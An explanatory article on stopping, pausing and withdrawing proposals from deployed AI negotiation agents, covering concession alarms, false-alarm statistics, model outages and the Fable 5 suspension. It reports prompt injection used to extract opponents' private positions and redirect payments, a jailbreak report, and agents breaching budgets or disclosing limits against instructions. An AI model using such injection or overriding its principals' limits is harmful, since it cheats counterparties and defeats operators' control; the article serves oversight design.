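# Kill switches and pause design for deployed negotiation agents

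## What a negotiation agent does and what a stop has to cover

A negotiation agent is software, usually with a language model at its core, that exchanges proposals with another party on a business's behalf. The operator is the business that runs the agent and answers for what it sends. The counterparty is the person, firm or agent on the other side. A proposal is any set of terms the agent puts forward, such as a price per thousand boxes, sixty days to pay, or a rebate above a certain volume. Some proposals are also offers, which the counterparty can turn into a contract by accepting.

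An operator may have to stop its agent in the middle of a negotiation because the agent is giving too much away, the model provider has a failure, or a legal problem has come up. This is harder than stopping most software, such as a program that sorts invoices, because the agent leaves proposals with other firms that those firms can still accept. Designing a stop therefore requires some contract law as well as engineering. There is hardly any research on this exact problem. The engineering comes mostly from work on software agents in general and from electronic trading, and the law is ordinary contract law.

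### Who uses them

Walmart is the best-known case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, explains why the company automated this work (DeWitt was a Walmart procurement executive). Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. About 20% had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, and hiring enough people to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than the bargaining brought in. Walmart gave the work to a chatbot from Pactum, an AI supplier (a company that provides the model or the agent platform, as distinct from a seller of goods).

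Companies give negotiation software different amounts of authority. Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used similar half-supervised systems for maintenance and operations contracts. Maersk at first used its chatbot mainly for inland transport. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, there is too little traffic there to justify an auction, so Maersk picks a supplier for a region in advance and the chatbot negotiates when a job comes up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also lists Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit, whose products manage procurement negotiations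 for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that the negotiated terms bind the companies.

Most of the evidence on the scale of these negotiations comes from the vendor, Pactum. Its *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) claims up to 10,000 simultaneous negotiations and a fastest deal of 87 seconds. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* claims more than 50 large customers with combined spending of $55 billion, and its *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* claims over 2,500 completed negotiations for Honeywell. These are marketing figures, and they are inconsistent in places, with the share of Walmart's suppliers who preferred the bot to a person given as 85% on one Pactum page and 82% on another. The field research in MIT Sloan Management Review, now about three years old,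 describes a chatbot running 2,000 negotiations at once, already far more than any person could follow.

### The parts of an agent

The language model writes the messages, but in many designs it does not choose the numbers. *FishBargain* (2025), an agent that haggles for sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu, has one component to extract prices, another to plan the next move and a third to word the reply, because a language model on its own gave poor results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents run a simulated business, similarly builds its artificial suppliers with fixed code that settles every counter-offer and a language model that turns the decision into chat.

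This division makes prices more predictable, but a wrong input still produces a wrong price. MIT Sloan Management Review overstated the benefit when it credited the procurement tools of its day with "eliminating the possibility of surprise results" because the same inputs always gave the same outputs. In the demonstration in Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the language models only collect non-binding prices, and ordinary code, the arbiter, sets the real price. It takes the buyer's private ceiling B, the seller's private floor S and the catalogue price, and lets U be the lower of B and the catalogue price. If S is no higher than U, the price is (U + S) / 2, rounded down to a whole cent. With a ceiling of $1,000, a floor of $910 and a catalogue price of $1,050, the buyer pays $955. If somebody enters the ceiling as $1,200 by mistake,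 U becomes $1,050 and the buyer pays $980, even though the arbiter has worked as designed.

A program around the model keeps the history of each negotiation, looks up data, calls the model and passes on its output. Mayer Brown's *Deal Structuring For Agentic Managed Services* (2026), which discusses business agents in general, warns that an agent's behaviour can change unintentionally when the model, the data, the prompts or a connected system changes. The operator often does not own all of these parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 general-purpose agents, describes agents that businesses assemble on another company's platform as a joint product of the platform and the business user, which neither fully controls. Whoever orders a stop may therefore be able to shut down only some of the parts directly and have to ask another company to stop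 the rest.

People set the limits before the agent starts. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's staff asked a new customer what it wanted on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, what it would trade for what, and what its red lines were. After launch, the human buyer is no longer involved in the negotiation, but Pactum says that anything outside the limits goes to a person immediately. If the table that holds a limit is wrong, however, the agent stays within the wrong limit and escalates nothing.

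Limits still matter when the model is good, because a better model prevents only some bad deals. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-offs that surround real systems. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle class did so in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. But a better model does not fix a wrong price table, a problem the experiments did not test because they gave every model the correct figures.

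The agent reaches the counterparty through its message channels, which may be a chat window, email, or a direct link between two systems. In Procurement Magazine's *How Pactum AI Is Rewiring Procurement Negotiations* (2025), a Pactum director describes a typical flow in which the software pulls the purchase request and the supplier's details, decides whether there is anything to negotiate, and opens a text chat about price and payment. Free text is hard to stop because the agent can make commitments in it that a control watching only the price field would miss. In *E-Commerce Bench*, for example, an agent can join a supplier's membership programme just by saying so in the chat; a classifier detects the intention in its wording and bills it $1,000. Counterparties can also use the message channels to attack the agent. PYMNTS reports that in a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between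 agents, one entrant got its opponents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, hiding instructions for the other side's model in an ordinary message.

The last component is the purchasing system, where a deal becomes an order. Pactum (2026) announced an agent that works inside the purchasing software of SAP and Coupa and checks requests against approved price lists before the negotiating agents begin. When Walmart was preparing its pilot, Chain Store Age reported that a completed negotiation would automatically update the company's business systems. The purchasing system is easy to forget in an emergency, but if it confirms deals automatically, it can keep confirming them after the agent has stopped.

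### One proposal, from draft to deal

When an agent bids for cardboard boxes, for example, the program sets a price and the model writes the message. At this point the bid exists only on the operator's side, and the operator can delete it without consequence.

The bid then enters a queue. In *LLM-X* (2026), a research prototype for negotiation between personal agents, a gateway checks each message's sender and format before queuing it. A queued bid is still harmless as long as the operator can reach the queue. But the queue may well be a separate component that keeps running after the operator shuts down the model.

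Sending the bid is what engineers call a commit point, the moment after which the sender can no longer undo an action on its own. Once the supplier has received the bid, the operator can write to say that it no longer stands, but cannot delete it from the supplier's inbox.

The supplier may ignore the bid, counter it or accept it. In some arrangements, the parties have also made the contract depend on confirmation, which is the operator's final approval. In Cognizant's demonstration, the buyer must explicitly approve an offer before the system holds any money. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) explains that such controls are needed because a language model negotiating on its own may make concessions beyond its authority. At Maersk, a person gives the approval. Where no person does, acceptance and confirmation can happen within the same second,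 or there may be no separate confirmation. The stage at which the operator becomes legally bound depends on the wording and the applicable law.

### A stop at 14:06

In a hypothetical case, a buyer's agent has 400 negotiations open, 120 of them for packaging. At 14:00 a wrong price table goes live, and the agent starts bidding above its true limit for packaging. An alarm sounds at 14:05, and a person orders a stop at 14:06. The buyer overpays by 3,000 euros on each faulty deal that goes through.

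| State of the negotiation at 14:06 | Negotiations | Of these, above the limit | Overpayment at stake (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No proposal outstanding | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposal queued, not yet sent | 40 | 20 | 60,000 |
| Proposal received, unanswered | 100 | 30 | 90,000 |
| Proposal accepted, not yet confirmed | 12 | 4 | 12,000 |
| Deal confirmed | 8 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Total | 400 | 56 | 168,000 |

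All 56 faulty proposals are for packaging. Of these, 36 went out in the six minutes between the wrong table and the order to stop, and the other 20 are waiting in the queue. The case is simpler than real life in one respect, because no message is in transit at 14:06. Two faulty deals have been confirmed within the six minutes. That speed is plausible, since four whole negotiations could fit into that time one after another if Pactum's figure of 87 seconds is accurate.

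### Three separate jobs

The order to stop the agent at 14:06 covers three different jobs, and a control that does one of them may leave the other two undone.

The most urgent job is to end the agent's ability to act. A kill switch does this from outside the agent, whether or not anyone can resume the work afterwards. In the invented case, it has to reach the queue and the purchasing system as well as the model. Faulty bids have been leaving at an average of six a minute, so if the switch cut off only the model, the 20 in the queue would be sent in a little over three minutes. If the purchasing system confirms accepted deals automatically, it would also confirm the four faulty ones. At worst, this would add another 72,000 euros of overpayment, even though the operator had pressed the button in good time.

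A second job of a stop is to save the state of the work so that it can resume. A stop that does this is a pause. Saving the state matters for all 400 negotiations, including the 240 with nothing outstanding, because the counterparty still has the history of bids and replies even if the operator has lost it. The simulated suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* adjust their counter-offers to how fast the agent has been conceding, and become firmer when it concedes fast. Human suppliers may well do something similar. An agent that restarted with a blank record would face people who were responding to moves it could no longer look up.

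Neither job does anything about the 100 proposals that suppliers have already received. Thirty of those are too high, and together they put 90,000 euros at stake, the largest sum in the table. Dealing with them requires a withdrawal, which means telling the counterparty that a proposal no longer stands. Switching off the agent does not make its offers lapse. If nobody withdraws a proposal and the supplier writes back "agreed" at 14:20, the buyer may have a contract at the wrong price, although its agent has been off for fourteen minutes. Being off can even make matters worse, because the agent isn't running to read the reply and the supplier may start production before any person notices. Blaming the software won't help much, since the company is responsible for the tool's mistakes, as Revilla and Saenz put it.

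An operator is in a better position if every contract requires its confirmation, because it can decline to confirm. It still has to make sure that nothing confirms on its behalf, and 30 suppliers will still think they have a good price.

Products on the market mostly address the first of these jobs, and not always well. The Index covers 30 agents, none of them specifically a negotiation agent. Of these, 20 had a documented way to pause or stop, and four had none even though they run autonomously. Staufer and colleagues also found that business platforms sometimes offer only a choice between stopping every agent and retracting the deployment. They worked from public documents and did not test the controls, so they could not establish how well the 20 work.

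The jobs also interfere with each other. A kill switch that blocks all outgoing messages will also block withdrawals, unless someone has kept another route open. A careless shutdown may also erase the record of what the agent sent, to whom and at what price, and without that record the operator cannot withdraw the right 30 proposals out of 100.

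## Detecting an anomalous concession

A concession is a move by the agent from its previous position in the counterparty's favour. A buyer's agent that bids 480 euros for a thousand boxes and then 490 has conceded ten euros. Few deals would close if agents never conceded, so an alarm has to pick out the concessions that the operator would not have wanted. There are three practical ways to define these anomalous concessions, and each misses different faults.

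In the running example of packaging bids, suppose the true limit is 500 euros per thousand boxes, but the wrong table lists it as 530. A buyer that pays 530 on an order of 100,000 boxes overpays by 3,000 euros.

### What counts as anomalous

A concession may be anomalous because it goes beyond a hard limit, such as a maximum price or a minimum number of days to pay. Economists call the worst price a party should accept its reservation price. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test for negotiating agents, counts a deal beyond the reservation price as a critical violation, along with prices outside the permitted range and invalid moves. Ordinary code can make this check reliably, but all 56 faulty proposals pass it because it reads the same wrong table as the agent. A partial remedy is to give the check its own copy of the limits, which a second person has to approve. Even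 a correct limit doesn't catch bad deals within it, such as an agent paying 499 euros every time when suppliers normally settle for 470.

Comparing a proposal with similar past negotiations can catch the use of the wrong table. If earlier bids for these boxes averaged 480 euros with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, a bid of 530 is five standard deviations above the average and would set off any reasonable alarm. If paper prices have been volatile and the standard deviation is 30, the same bid is only 1.7 standard deviations above the average and looks normal. The comparison also misses an agent that has been too generous from the start, because it measures the agent against its own record, and it is useless for a product the operator has never bought.

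The history also goes out of date when the operator changes the model. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the share of the bargaining range that agents kept ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. Differences in bargaining style between the simulated suppliers mattered much less, but the other side can matter a great deal when it is also a language model. Liang and Xu found that Gemini 3 Pro, as the buyer, took 79.0% of the joint gain from a seller running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max but 54.3% from one running on GPT-5.2. A supplier that changes its software can therefore make a buyer's agent look faulty when it is working properly. Records of human buyers are no more reliable as a baseline. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human and machine bargaining on an index of rigidity. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72, while a buyer's agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008.

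Under the remaining definition, a concession is anomalous if nothing the counterparty offered in return explains it. If the agent bid 490 euros before 14:00 and bids 530 afterwards, while the supplier has stayed at 540, the agent has given up 40 euros for nothing. This test needs neither a correct limit nor a long history. It does need some tolerance, because bargainers often make small moves without getting anything specific back. It also needs a way to compare the value of different terms. At 6% interest a year, thirty more days to pay 500 euros are worth about 2.50 euros, so offering them does not explain a 40-euro rise. A cruder test that checked only whether the supplier had moved would miss this. If a negotiation opens after 14:00 with a first bid of 530, the test does not apply, because an opening bid is not strictly a concession. An alarm has to cover opening bids separately.

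All three tests depend on knowing what the agent has proposed, which is hard to determine from free text. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that a price in a chat may be a binding offer, a hypothetical suggestion or a reference to market data, and that nobody can track concessions without knowing which. Making the agent put its terms in fixed fields beside the message solves most of this problem. Liang and Xu used such fields and had a second language model extract the terms again from a sample of negotiations. The two models agreed on the payment in all but one of 276 deals, where the agent had entered the price per unit instead of the total. With that error, almost any price would pass a check against the buyer's maximum.

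In the system described in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), fixed code sets every number and the model only writes the text. With this design, an alarm can compare the price in the message with the price the code produced and treat any difference as a fault.

An agent can also make a concession without changing its price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, seller agents built on three small OpenAI models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early in the negotiation, against their instructions. This weakens the seller in every later round, but none of the three tests would flag it, because the price under discussion has not changed.

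### How language models go wrong when they bargain

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an agent with $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent got the price down to $900 and bought the phone, $400 over budget.

The example comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine language models haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price and only the buyer knew its budget, which ranged over five levels from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. Buyers had instructions to reject anything over budget and sellers had instructions never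 to go below wholesale, so no deal could satisfy both sides at the lowest budget level.

| Model | Buyer went over budget (% of negotiations) | Seller went below wholesale (% of negotiations) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78 | 2.14 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
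| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |

The study's text lists budget breach rates above 10% for both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, but its table shows only Qwen2.5-7B that high. All nine models are now old, so the percentages matter less than the conditions under which the breaches occurred. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price and the agent should have walked away or bargained harder. An operator that tests its agent on easy negotiations may therefore see no breaches.

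Generous budgets led to a different error. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, some buyers paid more than retail, often after the seller had asked for the budget and the buyer had disclosed it. Buyers also settled earlier when they had more money, and the average discount they obtained differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the best and worst budget levels. A hard-limit alarm would not go off in any of these cases, since the agent was within its budget. The finding also makes the wrong price table a more serious problem, because a limit that is too high permits bad bids and may also make a language model bargain less hard.

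Weaker models did worse against stronger ones. Compared with a baseline of DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, buyers using a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers using one took in 7% to 14% less. The study and the Stanford article both describe the sellers' shortfall as lost profit, but the calculation uses the average price paid, so it is lost revenue, and the loss of profit could be larger. A difference of 2% is far too small for an alarm to detect in a single deal and shows up only in averages over many deals.

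A model that respects a budget may still fail to work out its own limit. GPT-4o-mini had the best record on budgets in the table, yet in Liang and Xu's experiments, 36.2% of the deals it made with itself lost money for one side. The buyer in those experiments had to calculate its expected revenue from uncertain demand to tell whether a price was too high. Of the 138 loss-making deals across all nine models in the main experiment, 109 involved a buyer that paid more than its expected revenue. Nearly all of them came from the two models that do not reason step by step before they answer. The bad deals came with confident strategic language, so reading the agent's explanation is a poor way to find them. It is safer to calculate the limit and check the price against it in ordinary code.

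Counterparties can cause errors too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from the agents of restaurants and contractors. In one experiment, some businesses used fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about rivals or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The price in such a deal may be ordinary, so an alarm based only on price could miss it.

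In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in December 2025 without asking them to approve any deal. The market whose deals counted produced 186 of them, worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave some people its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair. They were volunteers with little at stake, and professional buyers might notice more. Still, an operator shouldn't count on a person to recognise a mediocre deal without seeing comparable prices. A price alarm can also miss bad deals, such as when one agent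 bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

An operator also cannot rely on the share of negotiations that end in a deal, because an agent that gives too much away will score very well on this measure. Zhang and colleagues put 13 agents through the same 1,800 simulated price negotiations, some of which had no price that both sides could afford. The leading models closed deals at similarly high rates but differed in how much they gained and how well they kept to the rules. In *E-Commerce Bench*, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal.

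These experiments show which errors to look for and what triggers them, but an operator cannot use them to predict how often its own agent will fail. Zhu and colleagues put the limits only in the model's instructions, and used GPT-4o to estimate wholesale prices and judge when the parties had agreed. In Liang and Xu's experiments, an agent that walked away got nothing. The agents in Microsoft's market could not learn from earlier dealings. A deployed agent usually has more safeguards, but also more inputs that can be wrong. An operator can measure its agent's real rate of faulty proposals only from its own records.

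### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common faulty proposals are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 proposals are faulty, and an alarm catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. On average, it flags 9.5 faulty proposals and 99.9 of the 9,990 sound ones, so only about 9% of the 109.4 alarms are real.

In general, if p is the share of proposals that are faulty, s the share of faults the alarm catches and f the share of sound proposals it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

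sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Catching more faults barely raises the share of alarms that are real. An alarm that caught all ten faults would still be right only 9 times in 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to 49 in 100. Adding tests can also increase false alarms. An operator that runs all three definitions side by side, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, could wrongly flag almost 3% of sound proposals if the three err independently.

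A single alarm on an ordinary day is probably false, but the same alarm is much more reliable during a real failure. At 14:06 in the running example, 160 proposals are in the queue or already with suppliers, and 56 of them are faulty. With the same error rates, the alarm would flag about 53 faulty proposals and one sound one, so 98% of the flags would be correct, and that many at once would almost certainly have a common cause.

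### Holding one proposal or stopping the agent

A two-step response makes sense. When a single proposal triggers an alarm, the operator holds that proposal and lets the agent carry on with everything else. When there is a cluster of alarms, the operator stops the agent, and decides separately whether to stop it for every product or only for some, such as packaging. Holding a proposal requires an outbound gate, which is a component outside the agent that every outgoing message must pass through and that can block any message.

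The number of alarms that counts as a cluster depends on how many false stops the operator will tolerate. With 100 sound proposals in a window and a 1% false-alarm rate, the average window has one false alarm. If false alarms are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a false stop.

| Alarms needed to stop the agent | Chance of a false stop in one window | Expected false stops per 10,000 proposals |
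|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7.9% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.34% | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.05% | 0.05 |

A threshold of five alarms would cause a false stop about once in 290 windows, or once in 29,000 proposals. These figures assume windows that don't overlap. A system that checks the last 100 proposals after every new one has more chances to find five alarms together, so it will stop the agent somewhat more often.

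At the running example's six faulty bids a minute, an alarm that caught 95% of them would have flagged five in just under a minute, so the agent would have stopped at about 14:01 instead of 14:06. Until then, the gate would have held each flagged bid. Even if nobody had stopped the agent, only about two of the 36 faulty bids would have reached a supplier. But this works only if the alarm can recognise the fault. A hard-limit check that reads the wrong table catches none of the 36, whatever the threshold. Its misses all have the same cause, so it makes little sense to say that it catches 95% of faults on average.

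False alarms also often share a cause, so the table is too optimistic. If the price of paper jumps overnight, every sound bid for packaging may look unusual against last month's bids. A new model or a change in payment policy can do the same. Suppose all the false alarms fall in one window out of 50, when the market has moved and the alarm flags half of the sound proposals. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the agent now stops in 2% of windows, almost six times as often as the table predicts.

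A cluster of alarms is good evidence that something has changed, but weaker evidence that the agent is at fault. An investigator can check whether the flagged proposals share a product group, price table or model version, and whether market prices have also moved. Grouping alarms by counterparty also helps, since several from one supplier may point to manipulation. Alarms from the same negotiation should count only once, because one stubborn supplier can provoke five odd bids in a row.

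### What it costs to hold a proposal

Software can compare a price with a limit or an average almost instantly, so it can check every proposal with little delay. Waiting for a person takes much longer. If a review takes five minutes, the 109 alarms per 10,000 proposals take about nine hours to review. The reviews would prevent 9.5 faulty deals on average, worth 28,500 euros at 3,000 euros each, if the reviewers recognise every fault and the suppliers would have accepted every faulty bid. Reviewing all 10,000 proposals would take 833 hours and prevent at most 0.5 more faulty deals on average, worth 1,500 euros. Because nine in ten alarms are false, reviewers may start approving proposals without checking them properly, so the screen should show them the limit, recent prices for the same item and what the supplier has offered in return.

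The same figures can be used to decide when to hold a proposal. A flagged proposal has a 9% chance of being faulty, so sending it unchecked loses about 260 euros on average. Holding it is worthwhile unless the delay would cost more than that. For an unflagged proposal, the expected loss is about 15 cents, and almost any delay would cost more.

The effect of a delay depends on the counterparty. Language models can exchange offers within seconds, so a five-minute review of every proposal could take up most of the time in a negotiation between two agents. Liang and Xu's strongest models also took more rounds to agree than the weakest, 3.25 against 2.75, which leaves more proposals to review. In Microsoft's market, Bansal and colleagues found that customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third, so a late proposal could lose the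 deal. The experiment varied the order of arrival and did not measure the effect of a delay of a given length. The effect may also be weaker in purchasing, where a buyer often deals with suppliers it already knows. But a seller's agent could lose a lot of business if it held every proposal for review while competing for automated customers that favor the first one they receive.

The hold has to cover acceptances as well as bids. The buyers that exceeded their budgets in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did so by agreeing to a price the seller had proposed, and an acceptance can conclude a contract at once. If the gate checks only the agent's own price proposals, a message containing only "agreed" will pass without a check on the price it accepts.

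## When the AI supplier fails or a legal problem arises

An operator may have to stop an agent even if it is bargaining well, because the AI supplier has failed or a lawyer has found a problem. An alarm on concessions doesn't detect these problems, since the agent's proposals look normal. The documented cases involve chatbots, shopping agents and AI services in general, so applying them to negotiation agents requires some inference.

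Suppose the price table in the running example is correct, and the model fails at 14:06 instead. The operator has 40 proposals in its queue, 100 awaiting replies from sellers, and 12 accepted but not yet confirmed. All are sound, but sellers can still accept the 100 outstanding proposals, and the agent cannot read their replies.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What the operator sees first | What still works | Risk to open proposals |
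|---|---|---|---|
| Model unreachable | Errors or no reply | Queue, mailbox and purchasing system | Acceptances go unread for hours |
| Model withdrawn | An announcement, or an error naming the model | The same, and perhaps the AI supplier's other models | Acceptances go unread for days or weeks |
| Model changed without notice | Nothing, then perhaps odd proposals | Everything appears to work | Old proposals are sound, but new ones may not be |
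| Platform breached | A notice, possibly vague and late | Everything, possibly for the intruder too | An intruder may read the operator's limits or send messages |
| AI supplier insolvent | News or a letter, then perhaps a shutdown | Everything, for an uncertain time | The operator may lose its record of what is open |

Outages are usually short. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, from October 2026, cites a monitoring service that counted 45 incidents at OpenAI in 90 days, with a median length of just under two hours. Only one was major, and some incidents that autumn affected side services such as the advertising platform, so a negotiation agent would have stopped fewer than 45 times. The worst recent outage was on 3 September, when ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex failed for many users worldwide. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and full recovery took several hours.

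A withdrawal can last much longer, and the operator can't tell at the start whether the model will come back.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night neither was available. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

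Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the three days largely from unnamed sources. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave the government a report on a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat.

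The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The export control barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

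Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, but its customers' notice depended on when they saw the company's statement. Willison (2026), a software developer who had already read it, still had access at 9:01 pm and ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 and was unavailable at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive and nine hours after the reported call. The script received error code 404 ("not found") and a suggestion to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Customers who saw the statement when Willison did had about an hour to prepare, while those who missed it had no warning.

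Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order. It later tested other models and found that all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by taking the report seriously and fixing the problem or pausing access. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Customers therefore had no public rule they could use to estimate how long the suspension would last.

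The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, but at first only on its own platforms, so customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days of suspension, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds down to two weeks. A bid that a seller had 30 days to accept might have stayed open throughout the suspension.

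Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both customers and developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would not have kept anyone's access in June, because Anthropic cut off everyone. They might help under a future order if the AI supplier could keep serving customers who know their users' nationality.

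Bills before the US Congress could add another cause of sudden withdrawals. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two related bills, both called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September. Congress had passed none of the three bills by early October. Requiring developers to be able to halt a model doesn't determine how often anyone will do so, and the government forced a withdrawal in June without any such law.

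### Changes, breaches and insolvency

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Few purchasing negotiations would trigger the classifier, though one over a security-testing contract might. Two models could then handle different parts of the same negotiation, and a person would see the notice only if the operator's program passed it on.

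Anthropic announced this change. An operator that gets no announcement can look for changes by recording which model answered each request, where the AI supplier provides this, and by running the same set of test negotiations every day. If the results shift while the prompts, data and price tables stay the same, the model has probably changed. The operator should then hold new proposals and review those sent since the last good test.

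In a breach, by contrast, the agent may work perfectly while somebody else uses its access. The best-known case involved Drift, software from the company Salesloft that powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025. They stole OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another without a password. Mostly between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales records. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

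Salesloft published its first notice on 20 August, two days after the main period of theft. It asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce because of a security issue, which would invalidate the old tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the notice did not mention that tokens had been stolen. Google gave that warning on 26 August. Wiz, a security company, reports that the intruders had also entered a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August through Drift's email connection. Google disabled that connection, and Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens. Wiz advises customers to replace every credential connected to Drift, including those for services other than Salesforce.

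A negotiation agent's mailbox would be a more valuable target than most because it holds the bids and replies from every negotiation, and perhaps the operator's negotiating limits too. An intruder could sell those limits to the sellers or send them messages in the operator's name. The operator should therefore cancel the agent's access to its own mail and purchasing systems at the first notice, however vague, which it can do without the AI supplier's help. The agent can then no longer read replies, so people have to watch the mailbox. They also have to compare its sent messages with the operator's own log, in case someone else sent some of them.

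Insolvency usually leaves more time, but how much is hard to predict. An administrator may keep the service running while looking for a buyer, or the AI supplier may run out of money for computing and close within days. Either way, the operator's proposals to sellers stay open, but if the only copy of the negotiation histories is on the supplier's servers, the operator may not know what it proposed. The operator should copy the records at the first credible sign of trouble and stop opening negotiations that the agent might not be able to finish.

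### Hold, hand over or switch

An operator that has lost its model can hold all negotiations, hand them to people or switch to a second model. Holding is easiest. The 40 queued proposals stay in the queue, and a person or a simple program tells the sellers to expect a delay. But a hold freezes only the operator's side. The 100 unanswered proposals can still become contracts, and the 12 sellers who have accepted are waiting for an answer.

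People can handle a few of these. If reading a history and writing a reply takes fifteen minutes, five buyers can handle 20 negotiations an hour. The 12 accepted proposals would take them 36 minutes, and the other 100 negotiations would take five hours. In a two-hour outage they would reach only 40, so they should start with the accepted proposals and then take those with the nearest deadlines. In a suspension as long as that of Fable 5, they could reply once in each of the 400 negotiations every two and a half working days. That might be enough to finish the open negotiations, but not to start new ones at the old rate.

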